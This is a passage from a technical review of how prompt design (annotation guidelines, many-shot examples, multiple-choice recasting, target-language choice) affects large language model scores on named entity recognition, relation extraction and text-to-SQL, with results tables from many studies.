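Every addition helped, and in three of the four columns five examples added more exact F1 than all the written rules together. The exception is GPT-4 on the vaccine reports, where the rules added 9.2 points and the examples 4.2. These figures probably understate the effect of the examples, because the rules were added first, so any gain that either could have produced was counted toward the rules. The team didn't test examples without rules. Some of the differences are also very small. The test summaries contained only 284 entities, so GPT-4's 1.2-point gain there from written rules amounts to a handful of entities.

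Most of GPT-4's remaining errors on the summaries were about where an entity starts or ends. With the full prompt, it trailed BioClinicalBERT, a small model fine-tuned on the training data, by 4.0 points in relaxed F1 but by 19.2 in exact F1. Typical errors involved whether to include "the" in "the study drug" or "another large" in "another large stroke". The GPT models also often marked abnormal test results, such as "a blood sugar level of 40", as medical problems. Hu and colleagues considered this clinically sensible, but it did not match the answer key.

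### Whole manuals in the prompt

More recent models can take in a complete set of guidelines. Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026), in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, compared a minimal prompt, which listed the entity types and the output format, with one that also contained the original manual for human annotators. They scored GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's reasoning model on 100 abstracts from each of three biomedical datasets:

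| Dataset | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI Disease | 46 → 73 | 40 → 63 | 31 → 55 |
| BC5CDR | 80 → 85 | 68 → 76 | 58 → 64 |
| BioRED | 74 → 76 | 61 → 67 | 45 → 53 |

The gains were several times larger on NCBI Disease than on BC5CDR, although both datasets consist of medical abstracts and cover diseases. The annotation schemes probably explain the difference. BC5CDR has two types, chemical and disease, which mean roughly what anyone would expect. NCBI Disease divides diseases into specific diseases, classes of disease, composite mentions and modifiers (disease names that describe another noun, such as a gene). A model can know a lot of medicine and still not guess how the annotators separated these categories.

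The guidelines affected GPT-5's scores much more than reasoning effort did. With the guidelines in the prompt, GPT-5 scored 73 on NCBI Disease at high effort and 69 at low effort. Its low-effort score with the guidelines was far above its high-effort score without them. For DeepSeek, the choice of model mattered about as much as the guidelines, since the non-reasoning version scored only 29 with them.

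Kim and colleagues also had the models improve the manuals. The model annotated ten labelled abstracts, and the researchers' procedure picked out its most frequent kind of error. The model then compared those errors with cases it had got right, wrote a general rule with exceptions, and added the rule to the manual. On NCBI Disease, GPT-5 had been missing symptoms in lists, so the new rule was to label each item. The cycle repeated until the score on the ten abstracts stopped rising. On the 100 test abstracts, the revised manuals raised scores by only one to three points, which may be the largest gain possible from ten abstracts.

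Guidelines don't always help. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025), an earlier case study by some of the same researchers, found that F1 was unexpectedly lower with the guidelines in the prompt. The model skipped some disease names that are also gene names, such as "adenomatous polyposis coli", although the answer key lists them as diseases.

Models can also fail to apply guidelines they have been given. *Universal NER v2* (2026), which covers many languages, gave three models the annotation guidelines and asked them to annotate each sentence. On one English dataset, human annotators marked 682 entities and GPT marked 1,262, apparently including many generic references to organisations. In Hebrew and Korean, all three models marked 30–60% fewer entities than people did. The study did not test the models without the guidelines, so the guidelines may still have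 improved the scores, but even with them the models and the human annotators clearly differed on what to count as a name.

### From ten examples to five hundred

When context windows held a few thousand tokens, researchers concentrated on choosing a few good examples, and some thought that adding more could make results worse. Later models can read about a million tokens, which allowed Agarwal and colleagues to test prompts with hundreds or thousands of examples in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024). According to *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2026), these prompts performed much better than few-shot prompts and, on certain tasks, approached or matched the results of fine-tuning.

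Zhang and colleagues applied the method to NER. Their prompt has four parts: an instruction to put tags around each entity and leave the rest of the text unchanged, a list of the entity types, the examples, and the test sentence. In their format, the right answer for the embassy sentence would be:

```
The <entity type="organisation">Dutch embassy</entity> in
<entity type="place">Cairo</entity> hired
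<entity type="person">Leila Haddad</entity> in March.
```

The model copies the whole sentence, so every tag has an exact position and a program can convert the output into word-by-word labels for scoring.

They used this prompt on CrossNER, a benchmark with five subject areas, each with its own long list of entity types and only 100 or 200 labelled training sentences. Zhang and colleagues drew 100 sentences at random for each subject and used the same 100 for every test item. The last column of the table adds correction prompts:

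| Subject | Zero-shot | 100 examples | Gain | 100 examples and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 49.03 | 83.72 | 34.69 | 85.68 |
| Literature | 61.49 | 77.83 | 16.34 | 80.35 |
| Artificial intelligence | 59.68 | 74.82 | 15.14 | 77.95 |
| Politics | 72.25 | 83.05 | 10.80 | 85.15 |
| Science | 68.44 | 77.79 | 9.35 | 80.12 |
| Average | 62.18 | 79.44 | 17.26 | 81.85 |

Music had the lowest zero-shot score by more than ten points, but the highest score when the model was given examples. So the zero-shot scores were a poor guide even to which subjects were hard for the model.

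To correct the model's answer, the team gave it back to the model three times, asking it first to remove wrongly marked entities, then to add missing ones and finally to fix wrong types. Each prompt included examples of that kind of mistake and its correction. The team collected these by running the model on sentences they had already labelled, so the extra 2.41 points required more computation but no more annotation. A single prompt covering all three kinds of mistake added only 1.06 points. When the team had earlier asked the model just to check its work and fix any errors, it often deleted correct entities.

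The team also used the method to train small models. DeepSeek-V3, prompted with the 100 examples, labelled 2,000 more sentences for each subject and corrected its less confident answers. A BERT model trained on the resulting data averaged 84.80, higher than any of the prompted scores. Small trained models still outperform prompted large ones here, as they did with GPT-3, but most of their training labels now come from a prompted large model.

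To find out how the score depends on the number of examples, Zhang and colleagues used four other datasets with larger training sets: questions about films, questions about restaurants, news (CoNLL2003) and social media posts (WNUT 2017). They tested seven models with up to 500 examples, which they either drew once at random or retrieved for each test sentence by shared words. The results for DeepSeek-V3 were:

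| Examples | Films | Restaurants | News | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9 | 51.3 | 64.6 | 46.1 |
| 5 random | 56.8 | 64.5 | 69.7 | 47.6 |
| 5 retrieved | 68.8 | 72.8 | 84.0 | 48.5 |
| 100 random | 69.3 | 75.8 | 86.6 | 53.5 |
| 100 retrieved | 71.3 | 79.0 | 90.1 | 54.5 |
| 500 random | 72.2 | 79.0 | 88.2 | 58.0 |
| 500 retrieved | 73.2 | 79.9 | 91.0 | 57.4 |
| BERT, full training set | 61.2 | 78.8 | 87.9 | 50.3 |

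On every dataset except the social media posts, the first 100 retrieved examples brought at least nine-tenths of the gain that 500 did. With random examples, scores rose more slowly but kept rising. Retrieval led by 8 to 14 points with five examples on those three datasets, and by 1 to 3 points with 500. On the social media posts, random examples were slightly ahead with 500.

As in the Arabic experiments, random examples also need far less labelling than retrieval. For the film questions, random examples needed 500 labelled sentences, while retrieval used a pool of 7,816. Zhang and colleagues estimate that labelling about 100 sentences takes a few hours, so a team with a new annotation scheme could get most of the benefit from a few days' work.

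With 500 examples, DeepSeek-V3 outscored the BERT model on all four datasets. But that BERT model is an ordinary baseline. The best published score on the news dataset is 94.3, about three points above DeepSeek's best. The small models in the study also improved with more examples but often stayed below BERT. With 500 random examples, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 42.9 to 80.9 on news and from 14.5 to 35.6 on social media posts.

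### Labelling conventions or better recognition

A model's score can rise because it has learned a dataset's labeling conventions, or because it has become better at noticing names and working out what they refer to. Kim and colleagues argue that the gap between zero-shot scores and good ones typically comes from unfamiliar conventions rather than missing knowledge. The gains from their manuals fit this view, since the manuals explain how to label diseases but don't teach medicine.

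The clearest evidence comes from a breakdown that Zhang and colleagues give for the artificial intelligence part of CrossNER. Its scheme separates researchers from other people and countries from other locations:

| Entity type | Zero-shot | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 83.3 | 91.0 |
| Other person | 40.0 | 81.1 |
| Country | 78.6 | 88.9 |
| Other location | 2.9 | 56.0 |
| Metric | 4.9 | 76.2 |
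| Programming language | 74.8 | 72.9 |

A model that finds researchers and countries can very likely recognise other people and places too, so it probably sorted them by different rules from the annotators'. The same goes for metrics, since a model trained on technical writing knows phrases like "mean squared error" well. The score for programming languages, a type that needs little explanation, did not improve. Some of these types may be rare in the test set, which would make their individual scores noisy, but the overall pattern fits the idea that the examples mainly taught the model the annotators' labelling rules.

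Other error analyses support the same conclusion, though they disagree about which kind of error is most common. *LLMs are Better Than You Think* (2025) traced most errors on five datasets to spans. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026) found that generative models often marked the right words but gave them the wrong type, and suggested that knowledge from training conflicts with the guidelines. CoNLL2003, for instance, puts adjectives derived from names, such as "Permian", in a miscellaneous category. Recognition was a strength of the large model in that study, which identified a person, Marcello Cuttitta, whom a BERT-based system had missed.

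Missing entities are harder to interpret. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026), most errors on BC5CDR were missing entities, and type errors were rare. A model may omit a term because it doesn't recognise it as a disease, or because it doesn't count symptoms as diseases. Only the second reason is a matter of convention, and the symptom lists that GPT-5 skipped in NCBI Disease are an example of it, since a written rule recovered most of them in the ten development abstracts.

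No study here directly separates the two explanations. A study could do so by repeating for NER what Blevins and colleagues did for parts of speech, relabeling the examples under an invented scheme to see whether the model follows it. Without that test, conventions probably account for most of the gain where the entity types are unusual, but the share due to better recognition is unknown.

Examples seem to convey entity boundaries better than rules do. Zhang and colleagues had trouble getting models to correctly mark where book titles and chemical names begin and end, and report that adding examples helped more than adjusting the instructions. Hu and colleagues had similar results. On the discharge summaries, five examples raised GPT-4's exact F1 by 6.7 points but its relaxed F1 by only 2.3, which means much of the gain came from more accurate boundaries.

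### When more examples lower the score

In other experiments, adding examples made the results worse. *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024) found that one to five examples improved medical reasoning and text generation but lowered scores on clinical language understanding. The researchers suggested that irrelevant examples add noise. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) reports that the performance of Llama 3.3 70B fell sharply with a few examples and partly recovered with more. An evaluator who tried only a few examples would have concluded that examples harm this model.

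Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2024) recorded a larger drop in *Multi-label Sequential Sentence Classification via Large Language Model*. They asked Gemma 2B, a small model, to classify each sentence of a scientific abstract as background, methods, results and so on. On their own dataset, F1 was 47.6 without examples, 64.2 with one, 73.3 with five and 15.9 with ten. F1 also fell between five and ten examples on two other datasets, but by less.

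Lan and colleagues think the additional examples confused the model. A simpler explanation is that the examples may have left too little room in the model's window of 8,192 tokens. Each example was an entire abstract, printed once in full and again sentence by sentence. At the dataset's average length, ten examples come to more than 5,000 words, which in biomedical English could fill nearly all of the window. If so, the collapse was caused by the small model's limited window and doesn't show how examples affect models in general.

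The most systematic evidence that adding examples can hurt performance comes from Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025), who call the effect over-prompting in *The Few-shot Dilemma*. They gave seven models up to 160 examples for classifying software requirements, which are statements of what a program must do. On the larger of two datasets, which had only two labels, functional and non-functional, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B did best with about 5 to 20 retrieved examples and then slowly declined. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, Mistral 7B kept improving, and Llama 3.2 3B got worse from the start. On a harder version with twelve classes, the Llama and Gemma models declined steeply, the two GPT models held roughly steady, and DeepSeek-V3 was still improving between 120 and 160 examples.

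Both this study and the NER study by Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o. In the NER study, its scores generally rose up to 500 examples, so the model alone can't explain the decline in this study. Choosing between two labels depends on far fewer conventions than marking a dozen types of entity with exact boundaries. A handful of examples may therefore be enough to convey them all, after which more examples only lengthen the prompt.

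A second experiment supports this explanation. Tang and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o was doing badly on the twelve-class dataset because its labels followed an outdated version of an industry standard. They relabelled the data according to the current version, with nine classes. GPT-4o's score rose from 76 to 90.5, and every model reached its peak with fewer examples. Having fewer classes also makes the task easier, so the switch to the current standard doesn't explain all of the improvement. But the earlier peaks are what we would expect if the models already knew most of the current scheme.

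## Relation extraction: recasting the task as multiple-choice questions

In relation extraction, a system reads a sentence that mentions two entities and names the relation between them, such as employer or place of birth. The parsing and NER studies mostly changed the instructions or the examples, but researchers working on relation extraction have also changed how the task is posed, for instance by having the model choose among complete sentences instead of writing a label. In 2023, this change raised one model's average zero-shot score by eight points.

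### One relation, two prompts

Take the sentence "Leila Haddad of Cairo joined the Dutch embassy in March", with Leila Haddad and Cairo as the two entities. A labelling prompt lists the names of the possible relations:

> Name the relation between the two entities. Possible relations: `per:city_of_birth`, `per:city_of_death`, `per:cities_of_residence`, `no_relation`.
>
> Sentence: Leila Haddad of Cairo joined the Dutch embassy in March.
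>
> Entity 1: Leila Haddad. Entity 2: Cairo. Relation:

These label names come from TACRED, a widely used dataset with 41 relations plus "no relation". A multiple-choice prompt turns each label into a sentence about the two entities:

> Which option follows from the sentence?
>
> Sentence: Leila Haddad of Cairo joined the Dutch embassy in March.
>
> A. Leila Haddad was born in the city Cairo.
>
> B. Leila Haddad died in the city Cairo.
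>
> C. Leila Haddad lives in the city Cairo.
>
> D. Leila Haddad has no known relations to Cairo.

Both prompts are zero-shot and offer the same four answers, but in the second, the model compares complete statements with the sentence and returns a single letter.

*GLiNER-Relex* (2026) traces the idea of recasting relation extraction to 2017, when researchers turned relations into reading-comprehension questions. In 2021, others turned them into entailment problems, in which a model judges whether one sentence implies another.

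### What multiple choice added in 2023

In *Aligning Instruction Tasks Unlocks Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Relation Extractors*, Zhang, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2023) tried to explain why large models did well on many tasks after instruction tuning (further training on tasks written as instructions) but were still poor at relation extraction. They suspected that the models had rarely been trained on the task. Of four public instruction-tuning collections, three contained no relation extraction, and the largest devoted under 0.5% of its tasks to it. Question answering made up between 12% and 29%, so they expected that presenting relation extraction as question answering would help.

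They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series and Google's open FLAN-T5 models on 1,000 random test items from each of four datasets: TACRED, two revised versions of it (TACREV and Re-TACRED), and SemEval, which covers relations between nouns. The score is F1 over the real relations. A correct "no relation" earns nothing, but naming a relation for an unrelated pair lowers precision. The averages over the four datasets were:

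| Model | Labelling prompt | Multiple choice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 47.6 | 55.8 | +8.2 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | 46.5 | 55.1 | +8.6 |
| FLAN-T5 XL | 46.6 | 54.3 | +7.7 |
| ChatGPT (March 2023) | 40.1 | 46.0 | +5.9 |
| code-davinci-002 | 39.8 | 43.9 | +4.1 |
| text-davinci-002 | 43.2 | 45.9 | +2.7 |
| text-davinci-001 | 22.3 | 14.9 | −7.4 |

Newer models have long since replaced all of these, but at the time the multiple-choice scores changed the conclusion about large models. The best earlier zero-shot method, a small model trained on entailment, averaged 50.1. No large model beat it with the labelling prompt, but three did with multiple choice.

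The gains varied by model, and ChatGPT's score on TACRED fell slightly, from 44.9 to 44.2. The two models with the largest average gains improved in different ways. On TACRED, text-davinci-003's precision rose from 36.9 to 47.7 and its recall from 68.8 to 78.6. FLAN-T5 XXL's recall rose from 47.9 to 82.9, but its precision fell from 52.1 to 40.6. About 79% of TACRED's test items have no relation, so on 1,000 typical items these figures imply that FLAN-T5 XXL would produce roughly 95 wrong relations with the labelling prompt and 260 with multiple choice. Its F1 rose by 4.6 points, but someone building a database of facts might still prefer the labelling prompt because it produces fewer wrong relations.

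### Seven zero-shot scores for one model

Zhang and colleagues also varied the wording of the options and tried two other formulations. The table shows text-davinci-003's F1 on TACRED. For multiple choice, it gives the option for a senior member of an organisation, with X and Y standing for the two entities:

| Zero-shot prompt | F1 |
|---|---|
| Entailment, judging one relation at a time | 41.7 |
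| Labels only | 48.1 |
| Multiple choice: "The relation between X and Y is top members or employees" | 48.7 |
| Labels, each with an explanatory sentence | 49.8 |
| Multiple choice: "X organization top members or employees Y" | 50.1 |
| Multiple choice: "X is a chairman/president/director of Y" | 56.6 |
| Multiple choice: "X is a high level member of Y" | 59.4 |

Every row uses the same model and no examples, yet the scores span almost 18 points. Changing only the wording of the options shifts the score by up to 10.7 points, nearly as much as the gap between the labelling prompt and the best multiple-choice prompt. "Zero-shot on TACRED" can therefore refer to many different tests, and a published score means little unless the formulation and exact wording are reported with it.

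All seven prompts also used information that the sentence alone doesn't contain. The team used the dataset's entity types to remove impossible options, since a person, for example, can't have a headquarters. This can cut TACRED's 42 possible answers to a handful. Although the prompts contained no labelled examples, the team chose the instructions and layout for both the labelling and multiple-choice prompts by testing variants on 250 labelled development items from TACRED.

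Narrowing the options by entity type and piloting the prompts don't explain the advantage of multiple choice, because the labelling prompt had both kinds of help. Multiple choice also added 7.3 points for text-davinci-003 and 14.9 for FLAN-T5 XXL on SemEval, where there were no entity types to narrow the 19 options and the team had not piloted the prompts.

### Whether familiarity explains the gain

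Recasting relation extraction as multiple-choice questions helped most of the models tested. The evidence that it helped because question answering was common in training is much weaker, though Zhang and colleagues concluded that their results strongly support this hypothesis.

The team mainly argues that the gain did not come just from the option sentences explaining the labels. Adding the same sentences to the labelling prompt raised text-davinci-003's score by only 1.7 points and lowered text-davinci-002's by 3.9. The multiple-choice format with options built mechanically from the label names added only 0.6 or 2.0 points. Only the format and well-written sentences together produced the gains of 8.5 and 11.3 points. If a familiar format alone explained these gains, the mechanical options should have helped more, although their clumsy English may have reduced their benefit.

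With the entailment formulation, text-davinci-003 averaged 35.0 over the four datasets, more than twelve points below the labelling prompt. The team attributed the low score to a poorly chosen probability threshold and to the model judging each relation without seeing the others. Both explanations are plausible, and the second suggests that multiple choice may work partly because it shows the model all the alternatives together.

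text-davinci-001's loss fits the hypothesis, since that model had little instruction tuning. It would also fit the simpler explanation that a weak model can't handle multiple-choice questions of any kind. A direct test would train two copies of a model, one with many relation extraction tasks and one with none, and check whether multiple choice helps only the second. The study contains no such comparison, so the advice to match a task's formulation to a model's training data remains a reasonable guess about why some prompts work.

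### Summarising first, then asking

Li, Wang and Ke (2023), in *Revisiting Large Language Models as Zero-shot Relation Extractors*, instead broke the task into steps. For each candidate relation, ChatGPT summarises what the sentence conveys about the two entities, turns the relation into a yes/no question, and answers the question from the summary. The method repeats these steps several times and takes the majority answer. If every relation gets a "no", the result is "no relation". If several get a "yes", the method picks the one whose repeated summaries, questions and answers varied least.

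This takes much more computation than multiple choice. With three candidate relations and five repetitions, the model writes 45 short texts instead of a single letter for each test item.

Li and colleagues reported an F1 of 79.6 on TACRED, above the best fully supervised system's 76.8, but their figure counts correct "no relation" answers, which the usual measure leaves out. A program that always answered "no relation" would score about 78.6 by the same count. Under the usual measure, Li and colleagues report 57.7 for their method and 36.3 for a labelling prompt, still a gain of over 21 points. Their method also scored well above the 44.2 that the same version of ChatGPT reached with multiple choice.

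Both teams tested their labelling prompts with the same version of ChatGPT on 1,000 TACRED items, after removing options that did not fit the entity types. One got 44.9 and the other 36.3. The samples differed, but the large gap in recall (74.8 against 39.2) suggests that the prompts differed too.

The benefit of asking in steps grew with the number of candidate relations. On FewRel, a dataset of relations from Wikipedia, summarise-and-ask beat the labelling prompt by 5 points with five possible relations and by 16 with fifteen. This benefit depended mostly on the rule for choosing among several "yes" answers. When the team replaced the rule with a random choice, the five-relation score fell from 75.3 to 38.8, far below the labelling prompt's 70.1. The size of the drop implies that ChatGPT often answered "yes" to several relations for the same pair.

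### Pairs with no relation

Most pairs of entities in a text have no relation that the dataset covers, so a useful system must often answer "none of the above". Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues had already found that GPT-3 struggled on biomedical tasks to leave an answer empty when there was nothing to extract. Multiple-choice questions reduced the problem for text-davinci-003, whose F1 for deciding whether any relation was present rose from 72.8 to 78.4 on TACRED.

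Later open models still had severe trouble recognising unrelated pairs. *Hallucination-Resistant Relation Extraction via Dependency-Aware Sentence Simplification and Two-tiered Hierarchical Refinement* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-14B with a zero-shot labelling prompt on SciERC, a dataset of scientific abstracts. The model assigned a relation to 1,430 of the 1,475 unrelated pairs. This problem is easy to miss when a test includes only related pairs. When the test used only those pairs and dropped the "no relation" option, F1 was 37.7. In the full test, false alarms lowered F1 for the same relations to 22.8.

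A fuller prompt helped more than a larger model. Qwen2.5-72B assigned a relation to 86.9% of the unrelated pairs zero-shot, but to only 33.4% when the prompt also had examples and other guidance. For the 14B model, the average rate over eight datasets fell from 80.7% to 53.6%. But on a news dataset, the fuller prompt cut the 14B model's F1 from 64.1 to 31.2. Yang and colleagues reduced the average rate to 7.9% by training the model and simplifying the sentences.

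The formulation also affects whether a model reports too many relations or too few. *A Benchmark for End-to-End Zero-Shot Biomedical Relation Extraction with LLMs* (2025) tested GPT-4 and OpenAI's o1 on finding the entities and all their relations in a text. Both tended to report too few relations when the text contained more than a few. A model can stop early when it has to list every relation, but a question about one pair encourages it to find some connection.

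### Few-shot scores and incomplete answer keys

Examples had mixed effects on the 2023 models. Zhang and colleagues gave text-davinci-003 up to five examples, drawn from a pool with four per relation. Its TACRED score fell from 48.1 to 46.2 with the labelling prompt but rose from 59.4 to 62.0 with multiple choice. An evaluator who tried examples only with the labelling prompt would have concluded that they did not help with this task.

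A few-shot score can be lower than another team's zero-shot score for the same model. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *How to Unleash the Power of Large Language Models*, gave text-davinci-003 one example of every relation and got 31.9 on TACRED. Adding the entity types to the prompt raised the score to 36.9, and also adding a task instruction raised it to 38.3. Zhang and colleagues' zero-shot labelling prompt had reached 48.1, probably because it removed the impossible options, while Xu and colleagues' prompt listed all the relations. Xu and colleagues suspected that wrongly labelled examples from TACRED also confused the model.

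Errors in a dataset's labels also distort the scoring. In *Revisiting Relation Extraction in the era of Large Language Models*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2023) had GPT-3 find both the entities and their relations. For two of their datasets, one of drug side effect reports and one of news (CoNLL04), the prompt included 12 examples. Exact matching marks a correct answer wrong if it is missing from the key, so they asked crowd workers to review the outputs counted as errors. The workers accepted 51.7% of the supposedly false relations in the drug reports and 50.3% in the news. In one report, a patient developed severe breathlessness after an injection of goserelin. The key listed only "flare" as the side effect, so GPT-3's answer, "severe dyspnea", had counted as wrong.

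With these corrections, GPT-3 scored 82.7 on the drug reports and 76.5 on the news, slightly above the best earlier supervised systems at 82.2 and 75.4. This comparison favours GPT-3 because the workers reviewed only its apparent errors, which could only raise its score, while the published scores of the supervised systems had no such review. On a third dataset, the workers also accepted 36.9% of a fine-tuned model's supposedly false relations. The study gives good evidence that the answer keys were incomplete, but weak evidence that GPT-3 had overtaken supervised systems.

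On that third dataset, which has 24 relations, GPT-3 scored 61.8, against 92.0 for the best earlier supervised system. Wadhwa and colleagues could not fit a full description of the relations into GPT-3's context window, so they relied on 20 examples instead. They called this a limitation of in-context learning, but it was largely due to the short context window. They also tested GPT-3 on 200 news headlines from June 2023, which it could not have seen in training. Its precision was 62.0, compared with 78.3 before. They could not tell whether leaked test data had raised the earlier figure or the new headlines were a different kind of text.

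### Formulation in newer models

The closest recent counterpart to the 2023 experiments compares two other formulations. Mraz, Curk and Zupan (2026), in *Few-Shot Biomedical Relation Extraction with Large Language Models*, gave open models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families 400 medical abstracts with the entities already marked. The models either classified one pair of entities at a time or listed all the relations in an abstract at once. Every prompt described the relations and included a few examples. The team ran each model with its intermediate reasoning switched off and on, with these F1 scores:

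| Model | Reasoning | One pair at a time | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Off | 43 | 40 |
| Gemma 4 31B | On | 42 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Off | 35 | 37 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | On | 44 | 41 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Off | 11 | 34 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | On | 43 | 42 |

For the last model, the choice of formulation made a 23-point difference with reasoning off but only a one-point difference with reasoning on. Reasoning may make up for an awkward formulation, but three models on one dataset are not enough to establish that this holds more widely.

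The approaches had similar F1 scores but made different errors. Classifying entity pairs found more of the relations but also produced more false ones, often by linking two entities that were connected only through a third. It also cost up to 25 times as much, because the model processed the abstract again for every pair.

A supervised system scored 56 on the same abstracts, and Mraz and colleagues attribute much of its lead to a vague catch-all label, "Association". In one abstract, the text explicitly describes one molecule binding to another, but the answer key labels the relation "Association" instead of "Bind". A model that follows the written definitions loses points there, while a supervised system can learn the annotators' habits.

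The wording of a question can still matter a great deal in related tasks, and the better wording can differ between datasets. In *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026), a model labelled Reuters news articles by judging one topic at a time. F1 rose from 60.6 to 80.5 when the prompt described the topic as the article's main topic instead of something the article expressed. A similar change lowered F1 from 11.9 to 9.3 on European Union legal documents.

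None of these studies repeats the multiple-choice comparison on a leading commercial model. Christou and Tsoumakas (2026), in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on TACRED with a minimal zero-shot labelling prompt. The models scored 53.1 and 44.5, while a fine-tuned model with half a billion parameters scored 64.7. The prompt listed all the labels but did not define them or rule out any by entity type, and GPT-5.4 ran at its default setting, without reasoning. Its score is lower than the 59.4 that text-davinci-003 reached in 2023 with multiple choice and fewer options. The test items differ, but GPT-5.4 is unlikely to be worse at understanding text. Christou and Tsoumakas attribute the small model's lead to training on the task and caution that it does not show small models are intrinsically stronger.

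## Translating sentences into database queries and other formal languages

In semantic parsing, the model translates a whole sentence into a formal language that a computer can run or reason with. The most widely studied variety is text-to-SQL, which translates sentences into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Examples seem to improve SQL scores less than they improved scores on tagging or entity labelling. The choice of target language and information about the database can improve SQL scores much more than examples do.

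### One question and its query

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MCI-SQL*, use a question about a programming forum: what is the display name of the person who owns the most popular post? The forum's database has a table of posts and a table of users, and this query finds the answer:

```sql
SELECT users.DisplayName
FROM users JOIN posts ON users.Id = posts.OwnerUserId
ORDER BY posts.ViewCount DESC
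LIMIT 1
```

The query matches each post to its owner, sorts the posts by number of views and returns the name at the top. Writing it requires knowledge of SQL, the names of the tables and columns, and the fact that "popular" here means "most viewed". Text-to-SQL prompts therefore normally include the schema (a list of the tables and their columns), even when they contain no examples.

Exact match compares the text of the model's query with the answer key, ignoring trivial differences such as spacing. It rejects a query that is written differently from the key but returns the same result, such as one that first finds the most viewed post and then looks up its owner. Execution accuracy runs both queries and compares their results. In *Agentic-SQL Revisited*, Su, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-V3 three examples and measured 19.6% exact match but 51.5% execution accuracy.

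Execution accuracy can also count wrong queries as correct. *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL* (2026) notes that the official script for BIRD, a large benchmark, compares sets of rows, so it ignores row order and duplicates. A wrong query can also return the right result by chance. Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL* gives the example of a query that should have calculated a customer's average spending per order but averaged the prices of single items instead. It returned the right number only because each order contained one item. In a pilot training run, 32.8% of the queries that returned matching results were not fully equivalent to the correct one.

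### Replacing a rare language with Python

Many semantic parsers translate sentences into a language designed for one application. A model has probably seen little code in such a language, and ten examples rarely show every operation. In *Leveraging Code to Improve In-context Learning for Semantic Parsing*, Bogin, Gupta and colleagues (2023) replaced the special language in the usual prompt with Python and added a domain description, which lists the available classes and functions with their types but not the code inside them.

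One of their datasets, GeoQuery, asks about American geography. For the height of the highest point in the largest state, the original language requires this:

```
answer(elevation_1(highest(place(loc_2(largest(state(all)))))))
```

The Python version does the same in two steps. The first line uses Python's built-in `max` function to find the largest state and stores it in a variable, and the second returns the elevation of that state's highest point.

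The other datasets were SMCalFlow, which contains requests to a calendar assistant, and Overnight, which here covers questions about a social network. GPT-3.5 received the same ten random examples in every condition, written in whichever language the condition used. In the "new combinations" columns, the test programs combine operations in ways that the examples don't show. The scores are execution accuracy in per cent:

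| Prompt | GeoQuery | SMCalFlow | SMCalFlow, new combinations | Overnight, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original language | 37.6 | 42.9 | 7.3 | 23.1 |
| Original language, full description | 61.0 | 40.7 | 20.7 | 23.2 |
| Python | 72.6 | 58.0 | 28.0 | 69.2 |
| Python, names of operations | 83.5 | 59.6 | 46.9 | 71.5 |
| Python, full description | 84.4 | 69.2 | 66.7 | 72.9 |

Even the lowest score, 7.3, came from a few-shot prompt, so an evaluator who supplied ten examples would still have badly underestimated the model. More examples would not have fixed the problem, since on GeoQuery and SMCalFlow, one example with a description beat 25 examples alone.

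On Overnight, which covers a small domain, Python accounted for nearly all of the gain. On SMCalFlow's new combinations, the description alone added 13.4 points and Python alone added 20.7, but together they added 59.4. The description probably helped more in Python because the model's training data included many programs that define classes and then use them.

Bogin and colleagues also removed parts of the description. On SMCalFlow's new combinations, Python scored 46.9 with only a list of names and 65.6 when the description also showed how the classes and functions fit together. Adding the types raised the score by only another 1.1 points. In a separate test, they put each Python example on a single line, without intermediate results. This lowered the score on the same task from 70.0 to 60.4 on the development data, so part of Python's advantage came from letting the model work in steps.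 The lower score was still well above that of the original language.

The 2023 multiple-choice experiments did not show whether a familiar format helps because it is common in training data. Bogin and colleagues tested this more directly by trying other programming languages. Scala makes up 0.1% of a large public collection of code, compared with 2.5% for Python and 19.6% for JavaScript, yet it did about as well as both. SQL, at 4.9%, did worse than all three on GeoQuery. But even 0.1% of that collection is a lot of code, so the result may only show that more exposure stops mattering beyond some point.

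A simplified version of SMCalFlow's own language uses function calls like those in ordinary code. With a description, the score on new combinations was 63.9 for this version, against 22.0 for the original language. This suggests that a rare language can work well if it looks like common ones. Shortening Overnight's language without changing its style raised scores much less.

These gains required building a Python environment for each dataset, and the team left out some rarely used calendar operations. Python with the full description was best in all eight tests on the first model, but in only five of eight on a second model, StarCoder.

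The target language can still matter for newer models that already know SQL. *UniQL* (2026) tested models on BIRD questions in several SQL dialects. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 59.3% in Hive but 34.3% in Oracle. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 59.6% in Hive and 63.8% in Oracle, so the Oracle questions were probably not inherently harder.

### Choosing examples by the operations they show

For Arabic, the best examples were sentences that shared letters with the test sentence, but choosing examples by similar wording can work poorly for database queries. "How many singers are French?" resembles "Which French singer is the oldest?", but its query is more like the one for "How many flights were late?", because both queries filter rows and count them.

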